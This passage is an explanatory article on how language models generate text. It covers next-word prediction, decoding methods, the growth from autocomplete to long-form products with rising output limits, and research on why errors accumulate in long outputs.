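# From autocomplete to long-form AI text generation: how fast the capability grew and how its safety is assessed

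## How next-word prediction produces a text

AI text generation is the use of a language model to write text. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. A phone keyboard that suggests "you" after "thank" makes one such prediction and then waits for the user. A chat assistant that writes a twenty-page report makes well over ten thousand predictions in a row, with no user input between them.

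*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the formal study of predicting upcoming words to the late 1940s, before autocomplete or AI text generators existed. It credits Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the psychologists George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge. Shannon had people guess a hidden text letter by letter and corrected each wrong guess. Language models train in much the same way, but guess words instead of letters. They write by adding their own guesses to the text.

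### A predictor made of counts

The simplest language model is a table of counts. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, build one from three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". To get the probability that "am" follows "I", count how often "I" occurs (three times) and how often "am" comes directly after it (twice), then divide:

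P(am | I) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

The bar means "given". The remaining probability of 1/3 goes to "do". The start and end of a sentence also count as items. Two of the three sentences start with "I", and one of the two occurrences of "Sam" ends a sentence. Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the probability of a whole sentence, which for "I am Sam" is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9.

The same table can also generate sentences. A program picks a first word according to the probabilities in the table, then picks each next word from those that can follow the previous one, and stops when it picks the end of the sentence. One time in 27, this produces "I am Sam I am", which does not appear in any of the three sentences.

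The table predicts each word from only the one before it, and it gives probability zero to any pair missing from the sentences it was built from, so "I like ham" is impossible. Standard corrections move a little probability from pairs in the table to pairs outside it. Using more of the preceding words leaves a larger share of possible sequences missing. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them distinct. That vocabulary allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ different four-word sequences, nearly all of them absent from the plays. A four-word table built from Shakespeare has only six possible continuations after "It cannot be", so a program using it mostly copies his text.

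### What neural networks changed

A program trained on the sentence "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should rate "A dog was running in a room" almost as likely, because each word plays much the same role as its counterpart. This example comes from *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003). A count table cannot make the connection because "cat" and "dog" are separate entries in it. The paper instead gives each word in a vocabulary of about 17,000 a list of 30 to 100 numbers. A neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, then computes the next-word probabilities from those lists.

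Training adjusts each word's list of numbers together with the model's weights, so words with similar uses end up with similar lists. Because small changes in these lists produce small changes in the predicted probabilities, training on one sentence also raises the probability of many similar sentences that are not in the training text.

The method also made longer contexts practical. A complete table for ten-word sequences over a vocabulary of 100,000 words would need 10⁵⁰ entries, whereas the network that Bengio and colleagues describe grows only in proportion to the number of preceding words it uses. Current models, most of which use a later network design called the transformer, can process hundreds of thousands of words at once.

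The main stage of training, pretraining, needs no human labels. The model processes billions of words of text, mostly from the web, and at each position it assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Giving the correct word a probability of 0.01 results in a much larger penalty than giving it 0.5.

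Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are usually one token each, but Jurafsky and Martin show a German title of 12 words that takes 27 tokens. In English, 1,000 tokens are very roughly 650 to 750 words, but the ratio depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens are about 750,000 words for its older Claude models and about 555,000 for those with its current tokenizer. Two models with the same token limit may therefore differ by about a quarter in the number of words they can handle.

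### Perplexity

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text that was not in its training data. Take the probability that the model assigns to the whole text of N tokens, invert it, and take the Nth root:

perplexity = (1 / P(text))^(1/N)

The root in the perplexity formula makes it possible to compare texts of different lengths, since any long text has a minute probability. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with only three words, red, green and blue, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of exactly 3, equivalent to choosing among three equally likely options at every step. Another model gives red 0.8 and the other colours 0.1 each. It assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, so its perplexity is the fifth root of 1/0.04096, or about 1.89. Lower perplexity is better,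 but comparisons hold only between models with the same vocabulary.

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a contradiction in a long text can leave it almost unchanged. For example, a report that gives a company's founding year as 1987 on page 2 and as 1991 on page 30 is wrong in only one or two tokens out of thousands.

### The generation loop

A program can use a model that predicts the next word to write a text by feeding each chosen word back into the model. For example, Jurafsky and Martin use the opening "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary reduced to four words.

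1. The program splits the text so far into tokens, including any instructions and the user's request, and passes them to the network.
2. The network returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary: "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15, "that" 0.08.
3. A selection rule picks one token, say "all".
4. The program appends it. The text is now "So long and thanks for all".
5. The program goes back to the network with the longer text, and this time "the" gets 0.77. The loop runs until the selection rule picks a special end marker or the response reaches its maximum length.

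The loop never changes a token after adding it. From the second round on, the network's input includes its own earlier output, which makes up nearly all of the input by the end of a long report written from a one-line request. Many current models use the same loop to write out reasoning before answering, and the user may never see that reasoning.

### Choosing the token

Step 3 can follow several rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose "the" has probability 0.6 and "a" 0.4, but the most probable word after "the" has probability 0.3 and the most probable word after "a" has 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses "the" and produces a sequence with probability 0.18, while the sequence starting with "a" has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial continuations. At each step, it extends each one with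 its most probable tokens and keeps only the best few results. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes its use for finishing sentences in emails.

Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44 times in 100 and "that" 8 times. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. The network produces a raw score for each token, and the program divides these scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In a worked example from *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts "that" to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95 and the result is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words have almost equal probabilities.

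Other rules remove the least likely words from the list before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of candidates. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities reach a chosen total. This set is smaller when the next word is nearly certain and larger when many words would fit. With a total of 0.9, the program would keep "all", "the" and "your" in the first round above (0.92 together) and only two words in the next, where "the" alone has 0.77.

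The rule for choosing tokens makes little difference to a three-word suggestion, but it matters in longer text. Holtzman and colleagues showed this by having GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue the openings of web pages. Beam search repeated the same phrase over and over, because for the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition made the next one more probable. Sampling from the full list sometimes picked unsuitable tokens. There are tens of thousands of these, and each is unlikely, but together they have a sizeable share of the probability. Once one is in the text, the network has to continue from it. If one draw in a hundred picks an unsuitable token, a five-token phrase has none about 95% of the time, while a 1,000-token essay contains about ten.

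Beam search still suits translation, where the source text largely determines the output. A story or essay can plausibly continue in many ways, and human writers do not always choose the most likely word. Holtzman and colleagues therefore argued that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text, rather than the lowest possible.

Their passages stopped at 200 tokens, so the experiment shows why length exposes a bad selection rule but does not measure how often current models fail. Some providers no longer let users choose the selection rule. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5*, the Anthropic model, launched in June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0, does not allow top-k and requires a nucleus total of at least 0.99. These settings are very close to sampling from the full list, the method that produced gibberish from GPT-2. Most likely, this works now because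 better training has left far less probability on unsuitable tokens.

### How much text fits

The context window is the most text, input and output together, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Instructions, earlier conversation, attached documents and the response itself all take up room in the window, and generation stops if it fills up mid-response. The same documentation warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens rises, so a large window doesn't guarantee that the model will use all the text in it well.

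The output limit is the most tokens that a provider lets a model write in one response, and it is usually much lower than the context window. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a window of 1 million tokens and an output limit of 128,000, or roughly 71,000 words with the current tokenizer. Hidden reasoning counts toward the output limit.

When someone asks for a long text, a model may stop well short of either figure. The end marker is a token with a probability like any other, and a model may well produce it after 800 words, with 127,000 tokens left. A document can also be longer than the output limit, because a program called a writing pipeline can call a model many times to plan, draft, check and join the parts.

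### From continuing a text to writing one on request

A model that has only been pretrained continues a request as it would any other text. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. A model was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable prediction, since such a line could easily be one item in a list of exercises on a web page.

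*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. The remedy was fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples after the initial training on general text. Fine-tuning GPT-3 took three steps. First, contractors wrote the responses they would want to see, and the model trained on these, still by predicting one token after another. Next, the contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, shifted the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

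Users could also get GPT-3 to answer requests without fine-tuning by putting a few requests with their answers into the prompt, so that another answer was the natural continuation. Ouyang and colleagues compared the two methods. Their evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in the prompt 71% of the time. Examples in the prompt therefore helped, but less than fine-tuning did. Evaluators also preferred a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion. People who had supplied none of the training data favoured the fine-tuned models at about the same rate.

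Fine-tuning changes the next-word probabilities but not the loop that generates text step by step. After a request, the opening words of an answer become likely, and the end marker becomes likely where answers in the fine-tuning examples tended to end.

### Sizes of output, and what can grow

The loop can stop after a word or phrase, a paragraph, or a document. A word or phrase is the length of an inline suggestion, which the user accepts or ignores while typing, and it has to fit little more than the sentence around it. A passage of one or a few paragraphs has to sustain a line of thought for up to a page or two. A document is a connected text of more than about 1,000 words, such as a report, a chapter or a book, and its distant parts have to be consistent with one another. Producing text of this length is called long-form generation, though researchers set the threshold at different lengths.

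Greater length is easy to confuse with better quality or greater independence from the user. A model can fill 50 pages with repetition, and a better model may write a shorter, sounder report. Independence is how much text the system produces between one human decision and the next. Someone who accepts an email program's suggestions phrase by phrase may end up with 2,000 words that came mostly from a model, but they will have approved every few words. If a model instead produces all 2,000 words from a single request, the text is just as long and might be just as good, but no one has read any of it when it arrives.

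## What the products offered, from phone keypads to whole documents

The first mass-market text predictor guessed which word a user was already spelling. Companies then increased the amount of text a machine contributes at once, from a word to a phrase, a message and then a document. Products in 2026 return reports whose contents the user doesn't know in advance. Most of the older products stayed in use.

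### One word at a time

T9, short for "text on nine keys", came out in 1997. The Seattle company Tegic had designed it for keypads on which eight keys share the alphabet. Under the older method, a user pressed a key repeatedly to reach a letter, so "the" took five presses, one for t and two each for h and e. With T9, the user pressed 8, 4 and 3 once each. Each of those keys has three letters, which allows 27 combinations, and the program looked up which ones were in its dictionary. It showed the most common word first, and the user could press a "next" key to see the others. Someone who typed 3673 for "fore" might see "Ford" first. By 2010, more than four billion devices had T9.

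T9 users still pressed one key for every letter, and the program only worked out which letters they meant. It ranked the possible words by how common they were in general, regardless of the earlier words in the message. Some versions also learned pairs of words, so a user who often wrote "eat food" would get "food" as a suggestion after "eat". This used the count table of two-word sequences to suggest a word before the user had typed any of it.

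Touchscreen keyboards made such suggestions standard. SwiftKey, Google's Gboard and, from 2014, Apple's iPhone keyboard show a row of candidate words above the keys, and the user taps one or keeps typing. The keyboard adds at most one word at a time, and the user approves each one.

### Whole replies from a fixed list

Google's Smart Reply, launched in 2015, offered complete but very short replies to incoming emails. Chen and colleagues describe a neural network that reads the email and assigns a probability to each reply on a fairly small, human-curated list. Because the network only selects from this list, it can't produce a sentence that nobody at Google has approved, which is a stronger guarantee than any later product in this line offers.

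That guarantee limited how the replies could be used. They took little account of context and appeared only once, before the user had started writing, so anyone who needed to write three paragraphs got no further help. Still, Google reported in 2016 that Smart Reply assisted with 10% of the replies sent from the mobile version of Inbox, its since-closed email app.

### Smart Compose and the rest of the sentence

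Smart Compose, which Google introduced in Gmail in 2018, suggests how to finish the user's sentence. The user can press Tab to accept the suggestion or ignore it and keep typing. The suggestion depends on the email being answered, so typing Y brings up "Yes please" in reply to "Do you want tea?" and "You're welcome" in reply to "Thank you!".

Google used about 8 billion messages by Gmail users for the English model, four-fifths for training and the rest for testing. Nobody on the project could look at the messages. Software replaced personal names, phone numbers and rare words with placeholders and removed greetings and sign-offs, and the team checked that the model had memorised only phrases common to many users. The model uses the sentence so far, the subject line, the previous email, the date and time, and the user's region. The date helps it suggest "Happy new year" in the right season,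 and it uses the region to choose between "behavior" and "behaviour".

Nearly every design choice depended on speed. A response feels instantaneous if it arrives within about a tenth of a second, and Chen and colleagues set a stricter target of under 60 milliseconds for at least 90% of requests. Almost every keystroke triggers a new request, so the system saves time by reusing its computations from earlier keystrokes. It also runs on Google's own AI chips. The second generation of these chips cut the response time to a tenth of that on ordinary processors and handled 93 times as many requests.

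For each request, the program runs a beam search, which drops offensive words and treats a candidate phrase as finished when it reaches the end of the sentence or a maximum length. Then it decides whether to show the best candidate at all. The test is a confidence score, the logarithm of the phrase's probability adjusted for its length. In the usual form of that adjustment, for a phrase of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

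confidence = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Without the division by N, long phrases would nearly always score lower than short ones. For example, if a one-word suggestion has a probability of 0.8 and each word in a three-word suggestion has a probability of 0.9, the longer phrase has a probability of only 0.9³ = 0.729. But its average per word is higher, so it gets the higher score. Ranking phrases this way is the same as ranking them by perplexity, lowest first.

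Google set the threshold for the score according to how often it wanted suggestions to appear. A higher threshold would mean fewer but more accurate suggestions. When the model has low confidence, Smart Compose shows nothing, at no loss to the user. Being able to withhold suggestions also made one safety problem easy to contain. In tests, the model suggested "him" after a sentence about meeting an investor and "her" after one about a nurse, so Google removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. A program that writes a whole report can't skip the hard words, because it must pick a token at every step, even when the best candidate has a low probability.

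Google also adapted the suggestions to each user. It built a small count-based model from the user's own sent mail and mixed its predictions with those of the large shared model:

P = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(shared)

In tests on real user data, accuracy was highest when α was 0.4. When "Will this work for sm" was typed on one of the team's testing accounts, the shared model suggested "small group?", while the mixture suggested "smartcompose?".

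Chen and colleagues report that Smart Compose saved users more than a billion characters of typing a week. They also say Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users, which makes the average saving less than one character per user per week. Many of those users probably had no access to the feature or wrote few emails, so regular users must have saved more, but how much more can't be worked out from the total. Personalisation raised the rate at which users accepted suggestions by about 6% in relative terms, but the paper doesn't give the rate itself.

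### Accuracy by length of suggestion

The same paper reports one of the earliest measurements of how model quality and suggestion length interact in a real product. Its ExactMatch score is the percentage of suggestions of a given length that match the user's text word for word. Chen and colleagues compared two types of neural network. The LSTM is an older design that carries a running summary of the text from word to word, while the Transformer can look back at each earlier word directly.

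| Model | Weights | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 80 million | 84.6% | 51.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% | 67.0% |
| Larger LSTM | 172 million | 84.9% | 54.4% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 68.3% |
| Small Transformer | 84 million | 83.9% | 52.0% | 43.4% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| Largest Transformer | 310 million | 85.3% | 53.1% | 47.9% | 43.9% | 67.7% |

The largest Transformer beats the small LSTM by 0.7 percentage points on one-word suggestions and by 12.1 points, or 38% more exact matches, on five-word suggestions. Comparing the small Transformer with the small LSTM is fairer because they are almost the same size. The small Transformer is slightly worse at one word and 9 points better at five. Better models therefore improved mostly on longer suggestions, and a test of single words would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

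These percentages apply only to suggestions that passed the confidence threshold, which the team adjusted so that every model made suggestions equally often. The models' accuracy would be much lower on the next word of an arbitrary email. Each column also covers a different set of suggestions, so the fall from 85% to 44% does not show how the same suggestion becomes less accurate as it gets longer. The score is also strict, counting "Thanks for your help" as a miss if the user wrote "thanks for the help", although many users would have accepted it.

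Google chose a simpler, faster model for Gmail over the one that was most accurate at long range. The largest Transformer took about four times as long per suggestion as the small LSTM, and its overall score was less than a point higher because most suggestions were short. Chen and colleagues left a faster Transformer for future work. Gmail's suggestions in 2019 were therefore short partly because of the 60-millisecond limit, not only because of what language models could do.

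### From suggestions to drafts

By 2020 Google had brought Smart Compose to Google Docs. The documents were longer than emails, but each suggestion was still a phrase that the user had to accept. The Gmail version has changed little since. According to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, the Gmail version is on by default and works in English, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, the same five languages that the 2019 paper covers. Google warns there that the feature is not designed to provide answers and may predict things that are untrue.

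Chat assistants changed the user's input to a request for text. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a web browser could type a request and get several paragraphs back. Google added the same ability to Gmail and Docs in 2023 with a button called "Help me write". In Google's demonstration, an airline had cancelled a flight and offered a voucher. The user typed a short request for an email asking for a full refund, and the program wrote it using details from the airline's email. Another button, "Elaborate", made the draft longer.

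Smart Compose finishes a sentence the user has begun, whereas "Help me write" drafts the whole message from the user's description of it. The model therefore has to select and order the points, which no earlier product in this line required.

Drafts also make acceptance harder to measure. A user who presses Tab on a five-word suggestion has read it and very likely keeps it. A user who inserts a 200-word draft may send it unchanged, rewrite half of it or delete everything after the greeting, and each of these would count as one acceptance. A company would have to compare the draft with the text the user sends to find out how much of it survives. Release notes and help pages, which make up most of the public record of these products, don't contain such comparisons. They show what a company offered and when, but not how many people used it or how good the text was.

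### Tools that return a report or a book

Google added a tool called Deep Research to its Gemini assistant in December 2024, and OpenAI launched one with the same name in February 2025. The user asks a question, and the tool searches the web, reads what it finds and returns a report with references. Google's version first shows a research plan, which the user can change or approve. After that, the user may have nothing more to decide until the report arrives.

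A tool of this kind needs several parts besides the language model, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record when the company offered them to software developers. Anthropic introduced source citations in January 2025, web search in May and a tool for retrieving full web pages and PDFs in September. In October 2025 it added ready-made instructions that help Claude work with Word, PowerPoint, Excel and PDF files, so that a program could produce a formatted document instead of text in a chat window. Since February 2026, Anthropic's servers have been able to summarise the earlier parts of a conversation that would otherwise outgrow the context window.

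In October 2026, Claude also became able to write a small program for jobs with many pieces, such as reviewing hundreds of documents. The program runs many agents (models that work through a task in many steps using tools) in phases and combines their results. Developers had been building writing pipelines by hand for years, and the model can now design them too.

The time allowed for an answer has grown even more than its length. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a service, generally available since November 2026, that runs jobs that can wait, including those of the Deep Research agent, in off-peak hours at half the usual price for the model's work. Individual model calls sent through it have a target of 24 hours. Smart Compose had 60 milliseconds, less than a millionth of that. A model with hours available can reason before it writes and check its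 draft afterwards, which Smart Compose had no time to do between keystrokes.

Programs that generate books usually divide the work into stages. In 2023 Sudowrite, a program for fiction writers, added a tool that turns a synopsis into an outline and then into the text of each chapter. The writer can edit the result at every stage. Some authors now publish novels that a model drafted.

### Output limits

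The output limit is the only numerical measure of length in the product record. Providers set it for developers who send requests to their models directly, and consumer apps may allow less. Several of the figures below come from OpenAI's catalogue of models, which lists a limit for each dated version. For others, the provider's own page omits the earlier value. Willison (2024), a software developer who keeps a log of AI releases, quotes the announcement that the limit for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had doubled. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts GPT-4o prices and quadruples output tokens* gives both limits for GPT-4o, and an answer in the Google forum thread *How to expand Gemini output window* gives the limit for Gemini 1.5. The remaining entries come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo*, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o Long Output*, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that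 model's launch date.

The conversion from tokens to words is rough. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words, so the table uses 70 words per 100 tokens for Google's and OpenAI's models. For Claude, it uses Anthropic's estimates for its older and newer tokenizers.

| Date | Model | Output limit (tokens) | Rough length in words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
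| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192, including the prompt | under 5,700 | OpenAI |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 4,096 | 2,900 | OpenAI |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | about 8,000 | 5,600 | Google forum |
| July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8,192, up from 4,096 | 6,100, up from 3,100 | Anthropic; Willison |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 16,384 | 11,500 | OpenAI |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o, experimental version | 64,000 | 45,000 | OpenAI |
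| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 16,384, up from 4,096 | 11,500, up from 2,900 | The Decoder |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 32,768 | 23,000 | OpenAI |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65,536 | 46,000 | Google |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, batch mode | 300,000 | 225,000 | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 128,000 | 71,000 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 128,000 | 90,000 | OpenAI |
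| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 128,000 | 71,000 | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 65,536 per segment; up to 1,048,576 in total, less the input | 46,000 per segment; up to 730,000 in total | Google Cloud |

In batch mode, a developer submits requests to be processed later. Gemini 4 Neon reaches its maximum length in segments, and a text of that length would take about 16. When a segment ends, the developer's program sends back a marker and the model continues from there. The usual limits allowed a long article in mid-2024 and a novel of ordinary length by late 2026.

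How fast that growth looks depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's limit rose 31-fold from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-6 Astra, doubling about every 7 months. Measured from GPT-4, which is only eight months older than GPT-4 Turbo, it rose 16-fold and doubled every 10 or 11 months. The rise wasn't steady either. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 already had a limit of 128,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *Compare models*, and OpenAI lists the same figure for its newest models in December 2026. Because of a change of tokenizer, Claude's limit has grown 31-fold in tokens since early July 2024 but only about 23-fold in words.

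The amount of text models could read grew before the amount they could write. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, it advertised a context window that could hold more than 300 pages. The model could write about ten such pages in reply. Its window was 16 times the size of GPT-4's, but its output limit was half of GPT-4's. GPT-4 Turbo's window was 31 times its output limit, compared with about 8 times for GPT-6 Astra.

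### Why a limit is not a capability

A provider can change an output limit without making the model better at writing. Developers got the doubled limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by adding one line to their requests. GPT-4o had limits of 4,096, 16,384 and, in the experimental version, 64,000 tokens within about three months. The Decoder described the 16,384-token version's performance as similar to its predecessor's.

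Cost is one reason to keep a limit low. OpenAI charged $18 per million output tokens for the experimental version instead of the usual $15, saying that long outputs cost more to produce. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, a response that used the whole limit would cost $5.12.

A high limit also doesn't mean that a model can compose a good text of that length. When the experimental GPT-4o came out, Willison expected it to be useful mainly for translating documents and extracting data from them. The source document supplies the content and its order in both tasks, so the model doesn't have to plan anything. Anthropic lists long-form writing as a use of its 300,000-token mode, along with structured data and large amounts of computer code. Hidden reasoning also counts toward the limit, and for Gemini 4 Neon, Google Cloud includes the model's calls to other software, so the finished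 text has to fit into what is left.

A model can also stop far below its limit. In *Gemini 3 output limited to ~4k tokens instead of 65k*, a post on Google's developer forum, Smith described repeated attempts to get long documents out of Gemini 3 Flash, whose limit is 65,536 tokens. Smith asked for a document of 20,000 tokens and set the maximum for the response to 60,000. The model typically returned 2,952 tokens, around 2,000 words. Asking for a text "as long as possible" produced 2,982 tokens. Each time, the status code showed that the model had ended the text itself rather than reaching the maximum. A paid account made no difference.

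This is a weak measurement of Gemini because it is one user's report on one model, without complete logs, and a language model wrote the summary of the tests. Another user in the thread had the same problem, and a Google representative asked for the data, but no explanation followed in the thread. The report still shows that the published limit and the length a user gets can differ by a factor of 20. Smith got longer documents by asking for an outline first and then for each section in a separate turn, but still found them inadequate.

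## Why better prediction should allow longer text, and the argument that errors must pile up

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same arithmetic about how long a model's text can get before it goes wrong. Some argue that better prediction makes errors rarer, so correct texts can grow longer. Others argue that any fixed chance of error, however small, will ruin a text that is long enough. This question is separate from the provider's output limit, which caps how much a model may write.

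### Scaling laws

The penalty that a model pays in training for poor predictions falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power. A team at OpenAI described this pattern in 2020, and a team at DeepMind refined it in 2022. Such regularities are known as scaling laws. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the law for computing power as

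L = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the average penalty per token, excluding the part that no model could avoid. For example, even a perfect predictor can't know whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". C is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements.

Because α is small, L falls slowly as computing power grows. By the DeepMind team's estimates, halving L takes roughly 90 times as much computing power, and ten times as much cuts L by only about 30%.

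A penalty of L per token converts back to a probability of e^(−L) of getting that token right, where e is about 2.718. If each token is treated as an independent draw, the probability of getting all T tokens of a task right is e^(−L×T). Because this depends only on the product of L and T, a model with half the penalty can write twice as much with the same chance of success. For example, the chance of getting every token right falls to 50% at 693 tokens when L is 0.001, and at 1,386 tokens when L is 0.0005.

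### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta and New York University, used the same multiplication to argue that language models were a dead end. A slide from LeCun's Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) declares that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". "Auto-regressive" means that the model feeds its own output back in, as in the generation loop. LeCun pictures all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a much smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree (here e is an error rate, not 2.718), then for an answer of n tokens

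P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. According to the slide, this problem can't be fixed without a major redesign.

LeCun was more guarded in an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". He said fine-tuning could cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining questions are too varied to train for. He proposed a system that would work out its answer in an abstract form, improve it against a measure of how well it fits the question, and only then put it into words. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he still held that language models would not reach human-level intelligence.

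### How length depends on step accuracy

Step accuracy, p, is the probability that a model gets one step of a longer task right. In LeCun's argument a step is a token and p is 1 − e, but a step can also be a sentence, a calculation or a line of code. If p is constant, errors are independent and the model never repairs one, the probability of completing H steps is p^H. To find the length at which this probability has fallen to some level s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

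p^H = s
H × ln(p) = ln(s)
H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 90% |

Each additional nine in per-step accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the achievable length about ten times as great. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% adds 35 steps to the length a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9%, an improvement one tenth as large, adds 347. For a 10,000-token report to have an even chance of containing no errors, the error rate per token must be below about 1 in 14,000.

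LeCun's conclusion holds for any one model whose step accuracy stays fixed below 100%. But newer models have higher step accuracy, and the formula predicts that length grows rapidly as accuracy rises. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test of single steps would easily miss this growth. For the 50% length to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 4, so progress on the short test appears to slow while the length keeps doubling. The paper suggests that this could explain the steady doubling in the length of software tasks measured by METR, a research organisation.

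### An experiment on step accuracy

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant in real models. They wanted a task in which a model could fail only by carrying out the steps badly, so they supplied both the plan and the knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names one or more words, and the model adds their numbers to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, their total is 57. Adding "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) brings it to −39.

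In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the largest Qwen3 model, which did best, had less than a 50% chance of having every total correct. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models stayed correct for more turns, although the small ones already had all the knowledge the task needed.

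Step accuracy fell during the run, mostly because the models had trouble keeping the total up to date while also looking up numbers. They were almost perfect when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. A wrong total carried forward can't explain the fall, because a step counts as correct if the model adds the right number, even to a wrong total.

The drop in accuracy had two likely causes, the growing length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of past answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length alone, while models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. More errors in the record lowered accuracy at turn 100 further,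 including in the very large models.

The researchers call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes, much as GPT-2's repeated phrases made further repetition more likely. Errors are therefore not independent, and in this experiment this made long outputs worse than LeCun's formula predicts.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to do so. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right over continuing the text plausibly, and the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Simpler remedies worked less well:

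- Telling models to recheck the total each turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck itself.
- Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.
- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. That works for a running total because the latest figure is all the model needs. The last chapter of a report depends on the first, so a writing program can't simply drop the earlier pages.

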